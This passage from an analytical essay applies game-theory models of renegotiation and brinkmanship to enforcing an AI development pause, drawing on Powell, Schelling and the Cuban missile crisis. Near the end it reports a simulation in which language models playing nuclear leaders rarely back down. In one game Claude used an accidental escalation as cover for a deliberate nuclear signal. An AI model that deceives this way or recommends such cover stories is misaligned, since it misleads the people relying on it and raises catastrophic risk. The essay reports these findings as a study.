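A and B could make the stop harder to misuse by requiring other countries to approve any cancellation that the inspectors do not support. But a race would hurt these countries too, so they would have much the same motive to approve. They might refuse if they would lose something by approving, such as compensation that B owed them after a confirmed breach. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their test is the right one for more than two players, because smaller groups can make their own deals. Here, A and B could leave the wider agreement and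 sign a new one between themselves.

### Undoing the cheater's head start

So far, cancelling the gamble has meant going back to the old terms. Those terms may no longer work after a real breach, because B's researchers will remember what they learned even if B deletes its secret model.

In Gan's baseline, the response window is 12 months at the start of the pause, and the agreement is worth its monitoring costs only if the window is at least 6.9 months. If B advances secretly for a little over five months before A finds out, B then needs less than 6.9 months to finish. Unless B loses that progress, an agreement with the same limits would no longer be worth its monitoring costs, even if both governments signed it again.

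A also has reason to distrust a truce. Farrell and Maskin describe an argument by the economist Geir Asheim that players may refuse to cancel a punishment because doing so would expose them to more cheating. Once both have stopped carrying it out, one can cheat again and then insist on the original rules, which don't punish a lapse by both sides. B could finish its model while the draws were suspended, then point out that A had broken the procedure too. The argument works only if both sides still treat the original rules as binding after ignoring them.

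In the altered example, the head start does not save the threat, because A would still agree to return to terms that leave it exposed. A expects only 0.4 from the gamble, so it would accept any settlement worth more, including one in which B keeps everything and A gets 0.6. A would hold out for better terms in Gan's baseline, where a race is worth 1.0 to it, but there it would race on purpose and not need a lottery.

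A settlement could instead let A catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's other strategy for sustaining pacing, the firm that is behind races, and the leader waits for it to draw level if the leader is not too far ahead of safety research. Then both pace. Suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed and B races secretly for six months while A paces. B gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. If B then stops completely, A can catch up in three months without adding to the danger.

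If A only draws level, B still goes unpunished, since B risked nothing except the lead it hoped to gain. To punish B, A would need to be ahead for a time. Farrell and Maskin use a repeated prisoners' dilemma to show why such a penalty can survive renegotiation. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. After someone cheats, the offender must cooperate for a time while the victim does not, and then both cooperate again. In the simplest version, the penalty lasts one round. The victim does not want to cancel it, because it gets 3 instead of 2. The offender accepts −1 because refusing would bring only 0 and another round of punishment. Cheating gains 1 but loses 3 in the next round, so the penalty deters anyone who values the next round at more than a third of the present one.

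*A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2018) identifies an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their general result and corrects the proof under slightly stricter conditions. The arithmetic in this example does not depend on that proof.

The equivalent for AI would let A develop above the limit while B stays frozen under inspection. If the penalty lasted to the end of Gan's altered game, A would get 3.2 and B 0.6, so A would not agree to cancel. Catching 27 per cent of breaches would then be enough to deter B without any lottery. But with one country advancing, the risk of catastrophe in Gan's game is 20 per cent instead of 10. A would also gain from a guilty verdict, which would give it a reason to accuse B falsely, so A's intelligence agencies could not judge whether B was guilty.

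A would have less reason to lie if the penalty left it no better or worse off. Ray describes a lender who earns the same interest whichever of two projects the borrower chooses. If the borrower defaults, the lender can insist on the less profitable project next time, and has no reason to relent. An agreement that shared the profits of AI could likewise penalize B by giving part of its share to other countries. That would deter B only if it took away at least 0.7 on Gan's scale, nearly a third of what B gains from restraint compared with a race.

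A's turn in front also depends on whether B is willing to stop. In the prisoners' dilemma, the victim can safely refuse to cooperate until the offender accepts the penalty, because refusing gets it 0 while cooperating with a defector gets it −1. In Chicken, if B keeps its programme running, A gets 0.1 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so B may reject the penalty and carry on.

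## A contest of nerves after an accusation

If B rejects every penalty and keeps its programme running, A can still try to frighten it into stopping. Suppose A publicly accuses B of training a forbidden model under the military base, and B replies that the building is a metalworks. A then tells its laboratories to prepare to resume development, and B moves air defences closer to the site. Each hopes the other will give way before the dispute becomes a race that neither wants.

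Robert Powell, who had questioned Schelling's threat in 1985, later built some of the best-known models of such contests. These models help explain when such a crisis happens and how much risk both sides run before one gives way.

### The most risk each side would accept

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes a crisis in which each state can either quit or hang on. The longer both hang on, the more likely it is that events get out of control. A state's resolve is the highest risk of disaster it would accept if it knew that the other side would then quit:

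resolve = (value of prevailing − value of yielding) / (value of prevailing − value of disaster)

For A and B, the disaster is a return to racing. In the altered version of Gan's game, A gets 2.5 if B returns to compliance, 0.6 if A lets B go ahead and 0.1 in a race, so A's resolve is 1.9/2.4, or 79 per cent. B gets 3.2 if A lets it go ahead, 2.5 if it returns to compliance and 0.1 in a race, so its resolve is 0.7/3.1, or 23 per cent. A is more resolute because letting B go ahead would hurt it badly, whereas B would only give up an extra gain by returning to compliance.

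If both sides know these figures, there is no crisis. B can see that A would outlast it, so it gives in at once instead of running a risk for nothing. (This does not mean that A can deter B, because a B that gives in at no cost has lost nothing by trying.)

Powell compares the contest to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side willing to bear more risk wins, but both bear as much risk as the loser bid, because both are in danger until the loser quits. A side that expects to lose has no reason to bid, so a crisis happens only if each side thinks it may be the more resolute.

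B's resolve also depends on whether it would have to yield publicly. If B's leaders thought they would lose power by retreating in public, they might value yielding at much less than 2.5. If they valued it at less than about 0.75, B would be more resolute than A. A may therefore do better to make the accusation privately, so that B can close the site without admitting anything.

### One round with numbers

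Suppose that each time a side refuses to yield, there is a 10 per cent chance that restraint collapses into a race. It is B's turn. B can yield and get 2.5, or refuse and hope that A quits. If A doesn't quit, B plans to yield at its next turn. Let p be the probability that A quits. Refusing is better for B if

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × [3.2p + 2.26(1 − p)] > 2.5

The first term covers the 10 per cent chance that B's refusal starts a race, an outcome worth 0.1 to B. If no race starts and A quits, B gets 3.2. If A refuses instead, B can expect only 2.26 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 2.5), because A's refusal carries another 10 per cent risk of a race before B can yield and get 2.5. B should refuse only if it thinks A is more than 54 per cent likely to quit.

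B does not know whether A's president is firm or soft. A firm president has the payoffs given above. A soft president thinks that B's lead would do little harm and values letting B go ahead at 2.2 instead of 0.6, which means a resolve of only 12.5 per cent. B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the president is soft, and expects a soft president to quit and a firm one to refuse, so p is 60 per cent and B refuses. If A then refuses too, B concludes that the president is firm and yields. By that point the two countries have run a 19 per cent risk of a race. If B had known at the start that the president was firm, it would have yielded without any risk.

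A soft president could take advantage of this. If a refusal is sure to convince B, a soft president can expect 2.26 from refusing and 2.2 from quitting. But if every soft president refused, B would learn nothing from a refusal. In Powell's early models, irresolute states therefore bluff some of the time, and their opponents can never be sure what a refusal means.

In *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises*, a chapter of his 1990 book, Powell finds that as a crisis goes on, each side generally becomes more confident that the other is resolute, because an irresolute state would have been more likely to quit. If both are in fact irresolute, both become increasingly mistaken, so a longer crisis does not always clear up the uncertainty.

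### Why the more resolute side can lose

In the 2003 model, how long a state hangs on depends on its own resolve and on two reputations: how resolute its rival thinks it is, and how resolute it thinks its rival is. For any level of resolve R, let the odds be R/(1 − R). Powell's formula for the risk at which a state quits then becomes

1 − exp(−0.231 × o^1.5 × √m / n)

Here o is the odds for the state's true resolve. The state's reputation, m, is the odds for its rival's median estimate of the state's resolve, meaning the level that the rival thinks the state's true resolve is equally likely to be above or below. The rival's reputation, n, is the odds for the state's median estimate of the rival's resolve.

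Suppose A's true resolve is 20 per cent and B's is 10 per cent, and neither side knows the other's. These figures are lower than those in Gan's game and closer to those in Powell's examples.

| B's median estimate of A's resolve | A's median estimate of B's resolve | A quits at a risk of | B quits at a risk of | Winner if no disaster happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8.3% | 2.5% | A |
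| 5% | 20% | 2.6% | 7.8% | B |

In the second row, A has twice B's resolve and still loses. A would accept a risk of 20 per cent if that were sure to make B quit. But A expects B to have high resolve and to believe that A's is low, so it doubts that holding on a little longer would make B quit, and it gives up when the risk reaches 2.6 per cent.

Both sides stop far below their true resolve, because a higher bid improves their chances of winning but doesn't guarantee it. According to Powell, if each side thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 per cent, a state with a resolve of 10 per cent runs an average risk of about 1.5 per cent.

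His earlier models, in which the states take turns, give stranger results. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987), the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988), a state may become less likely to win as its resolve increases.

A reputation for firmness can backfire in these models. If everyone expects A to be firm, they will expect only a very determined B to keep up its denial. A may therefore take continued denial as a sign that B is very determined, and back down. A less determined B can foresee this and bluff. Powell also finds that reducing misperception of the other side's intentions can make a crisis less stable.

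These results depend on fine calculations that no president would make during a crisis, but they are still a good reason not to assume that A will win just because it has more at stake. B also has to believe that A has more at stake, and A has to believe that B believes it.

### How hard to push

In the models described so far, a state decides when to quit but not how hard to push. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, lets the challenger choose how much military power to use. Using more power puts more pressure on the defender but also makes nuclear war more likely. Powell finds that the challenger uses less power if the defender is likely to be more resolute.

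A's equivalent of military power is the size of its response. It could let one laboratory exceed the limit or lift the limit for all of them at once. If A thinks B is determined, it will probably choose the smaller step, which B may find easy to ignore.

Powell also finds that if using more power raises the risk more sharply, serious conflicts become less likely and minor ones more likely. An agreement that could collapse at the slightest provocation might therefore prevent an open race but lead to many small breaches.

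Schram and Kenkel (2024) also argue that the outcome of a contest of nerves depends on capabilities as well as resolve. They define these contests as disputes in which states bargain while taking actions that raise or lower the chance of a nuclear exchange. In the model in *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, states fight a conventional war over something they both want, and the war may escalate by accident.

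*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent more easily if it has an effective limited option, meaning a conventional operation that can succeed without escalating to a level the state wants to avoid. A would have such an option if it could reliably disable B's data centre without starting a war. Otherwise, A would have to rely more on its willingness to risk war.

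### What B would have to do to end the crisis

A wants to compel B to stop something, and compelling an opponent is generally harder than deterring one, according to *Deterrence* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this to the target's embarrassment at being seen to give in.

An innocent B has nothing to close, so the most it can do is let inspectors into the base. Suppose this would reveal military secrets worth 0.2 on Gan's scale. B gets 2.5 if A drops the accusation, 2.3 if B admits the inspectors and 0.1 in a race. Its resolve is 0.2/2.4, or about 8 per cent. A guilty B has a resolve of 23 per cent, so A might take a long refusal as a sign of guilt.

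But if the secrets are worth 1.0, perhaps because the base houses nuclear missiles, the innocent B's resolve is 42 per cent, and it will hold out longer than a guilty B. A therefore cannot judge B's guilt by how long it holds out unless A knows what else is in the base.

Even a full inspection may not end the dispute. If the inspectors find only furnaces, A's analysts may suspect that B has moved its chips elsewhere. Iraq was in B's position in 2002, when it denied having chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and let United Nations inspectors return. The inspectors found no stockpiles, but the United States invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that the stockpiles had not existed.

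B gains little by admitting inspectors if it expects A to keep accusing it whatever they find. A should therefore say in advance what evidence would satisfy it, and keep to that standard. This would also make yielding more attractive to B if B is guilty.

### Do nuclear threats make opponents yield?

Nobody has studied a crisis over an AI agreement, but political scientists have long disagreed about whether nuclear threats can make an opponent give way.

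Matthew Kroenig thinks a larger nuclear arsenal helps a state win a contest of nerves, because the state has less to fear from a war and so can accept more risk. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), which the Rising Powers Initiative summarises, compared the outcomes for 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises. States with a larger nuclear arsenal than their opponent were more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional military strength and for the kinds of states that get into nuclear crises. He also found some evidence that the political stakes matter.

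Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann disagree. Their article *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) examines more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to change another state's behaviour. Threats by nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in a 2017 book combining statistics with case studies, Sechser and Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence.

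The two findings are compatible. Kroenig examines which side does better when nuclear states confront each other, while Sechser and Fuhrmann examine whether having nuclear weapons helps a state compel others, including opponents without them. A larger arsenal could help in the few crises between nuclear powers even if nuclear threats usually fail.

Both kinds of study are also limited by the cases they cannot include. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists selection effects among the main difficulties, along with deciding which crises to count and what would have happened otherwise. In Powell's model, a state that knows it is less resolute gives in before a crisis begins. The most effective threats may therefore never produce a crisis for researchers to count, and the recorded crises are the ones whose outcome was hard to predict.

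Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is more useful for AI than their averages. They argue that a threat is more likely to work if the state making it could take what it wants by force, or if carrying it out would do that state little harm. Neither is true of A's threat to race again, because A cannot seize what B's researchers have learned, and a race would be dangerous for A too. Kroenig's result is more encouraging for a country that expects to come through a race better than its rival, for example because its safety research is further ahead. That country has more resolve, but it may also be more tempted to break the agreement.

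### A submarine near Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also began with a false denial. Soviet officials told American diplomats that they had no intention of placing missiles in Cuba. American spy planes then photographed the launch sites. In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model what followed as a game of Chicken lasting thirteen days. Neither side knows how much the other fears a nuclear war, and the daily risk of one keeps rising. The more a side fears war, the sooner it gives up, so the longer the crisis lasts, the tougher each side's opponent is likely to be.

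President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles, but set no public deadline. By 25 October Soviet leaders were willing to withdraw them in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba. They kept this secret while they looked for a better deal, so the crisis continued.

Two days later, American ships challenged a Soviet submarine near the blockade line, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Dixit and colleagues summarise the historian Serhii Plokhy's account of the incident. The temperature inside the submarine was more than 50 degrees Celsius, and the air was heavy with carbon dioxide. When the submarine surfaced at night, American aircraft dropped flares to photograph it. The captain thought he was under attack, so he ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo.

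One officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because the signalman in front of him had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. While Arkhipov waited, he saw an American destroyer signalling an apology for the aircraft. He told the captain, who cancelled the order to fire.

In an older account from a crew member, the reason was instead that three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov refused. Either way, the outcome depended on a few exhausted men, and neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had any part in their decision.

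There were other such events. On the same day, a local Soviet commander interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended, and his forces shot down an American spy plane. At another point in the crisis, General Curtis LeMay sent American nuclear bombers past their usual turnaround points without the president's knowledge. The American navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures, although the defence secretary had told it to be more cautious. An AI company that kept preparing for a race after its government told it to wait would create the same kind of risk.

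The people involved disagreed widely about the danger. Kennedy put the chance of war at 20 per cent on the day the blockade began, and later reportedly at between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put it between one in 1,000 and one in 100, because they thought Khrushchev had to back down. Ellsberg had not known how far the leaders were losing control, and he later decided that the higher estimates were right. A government that intends to run a 5 per cent risk could therefore be running a much larger one.

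The submarine incident is good evidence that the risk was real and that leaders did not control it, but weaker evidence that such risks make opponents yield. The Soviet leadership had decided as early as 22 October, before any of these incidents, not to let the crisis lead to war. Kennedy also made concessions. He promised not to invade Cuba and privately offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, though Khrushchev seems to have decided to back down before the Turkey offer reached him.

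Marc Trachtenberg, whose work Powell cites, concluded that American officials believed a nuclear war could begin without anyone deciding to start one. They accepted some of this risk and deliberately used it to influence the Soviet Union. On this evidence, leaders use Schelling's kind of threat even though they cannot measure the risk or keep it within the limits they intend.

### Language models in a simulated crisis

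Leaders facing such a crisis today might ask an AI system for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how the large language models GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google behave as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

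In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, without numbers showing how severe each one was.

Payne also included accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew it was an accident, while the opponent saw what looked like a deliberate move. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games.

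Threats and attacks rarely made the opponent back off. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes. When a player actually used tactical nuclear weapons or anything more severe, opponents de-escalated 18 per cent of the time. They more often escalated in return. Players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games.

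Even when they were losing, the models never chose any of the eight listed ways to give ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices.

Schelling's threat works only if the target is willing to yield. In Powell's models, each side always considers quitting. If the advisers on both sides never recommended quitting, more pressure would increase the danger without bringing the dispute closer to an end.

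GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. In one game it chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets, but an accident turned the strikes into an all-out nuclear war.

A dispute over a secret AI project has a deadline, because A has to act before B finishes. An adviser that seemed careful in ordinary exercises might therefore recommend drastic steps in the last week of the response window. Anyone planning to use such an adviser should test it with and without time pressure.

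The models also tried to exploit accidents. In one case, Claude reasoned that its opponent did not know Claude's earlier escalation had been accidental, so Claude could use the incident as cover for a deliberate nuclear signal. If A's company resumed training without permission, an adviser could likewise suggest that the government pretend it had ordered the training.

The simulation is much weaker evidence of how often real advisers would make these mistakes. Payne's models played leaders who were trying to win, not officials presenting options to a president. The countries were invented, and the rules for victory were fixed. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain some of the deadlines' apparent effect. Twenty-one games are also too few to compare the models reliably.

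The results also differed greatly between models. Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn of a game against a copy of itself, while GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns without using any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

In a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, cited by Payne, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Payne suggests this may be because models do not feel the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Pauly and McDermott treat differences in leaders' emotional self-control as a source of the chance in Schelling's threat. An AI adviser without fear might not panic after a false alarm, but it might also fail to account for why anyone would want to stop.

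### What an incident channel would change

The planned US–China channel for AI incidents could carry messages like the apology that Arkhipov saw. If one of A's companies resumed training without permission, A could tell B within hours that the government had not ordered it. In Payne's simulation, only the side that suffered an accident knew about it.

B would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered the training would say the same thing. So A would also need to send evidence, such as computing records or proof that it had shut the project down. An innocent B could use the channel to invite inspectors or explain unusual electricity use.

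A channel would not make either side reveal how much risk it would accept. On 25 October 1962 the Soviet leadership could have told Kennedy its minimum terms, but it had a reason to wait for better ones, and A and B would have the same reason.

The channel could even weaken A's threat. If it makes each week of the crisis less dangerous, both sides hold out longer, and the delay helps B because its AI model gets closer to completion every week. Powell cites a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff that the total risk does not depend on how fast the risk rises, because both sides quit sooner when it rises faster and hold out longer when it rises more slowly, but this result comes from a basic model in which delay does not favor either side.

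Suppose B is guilty and needs eight more weeks, and the dispute carries a 5 per cent risk of a race each week. If B holds out for all eight weeks, the total risk is 34 per cent. That is more than B's limit of 23 per cent, so B gives in if it expects A to hold out too. If a channel prevents enough misunderstandings to cut the weekly risk to 3 per cent, the total falls to 22 per cent, and B carries on.

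An innocent B benefits much more. Without a channel, its dispute with A might also last eight weeks, with the same 34 per cent risk. If the channel lets B clear up the alarm in two weeks, at a risk of 3 per cent a week, the total risk is only about 6 per cent.

A could keep most of this benefit and still pressure a guilty B by waiting before raising the risk. If B has not explained the alarm after two weeks, A could take a step that brings the weekly risk back to 5 per cent. A guilty B that held out for all eight weeks would then face a total risk of 31 per cent, again more than it would accept. But the lower and higher weekly risks differ by only two percentage points, and in 1962 even people inside the American government disagreed about the risk of war by a factor of 20 or more.
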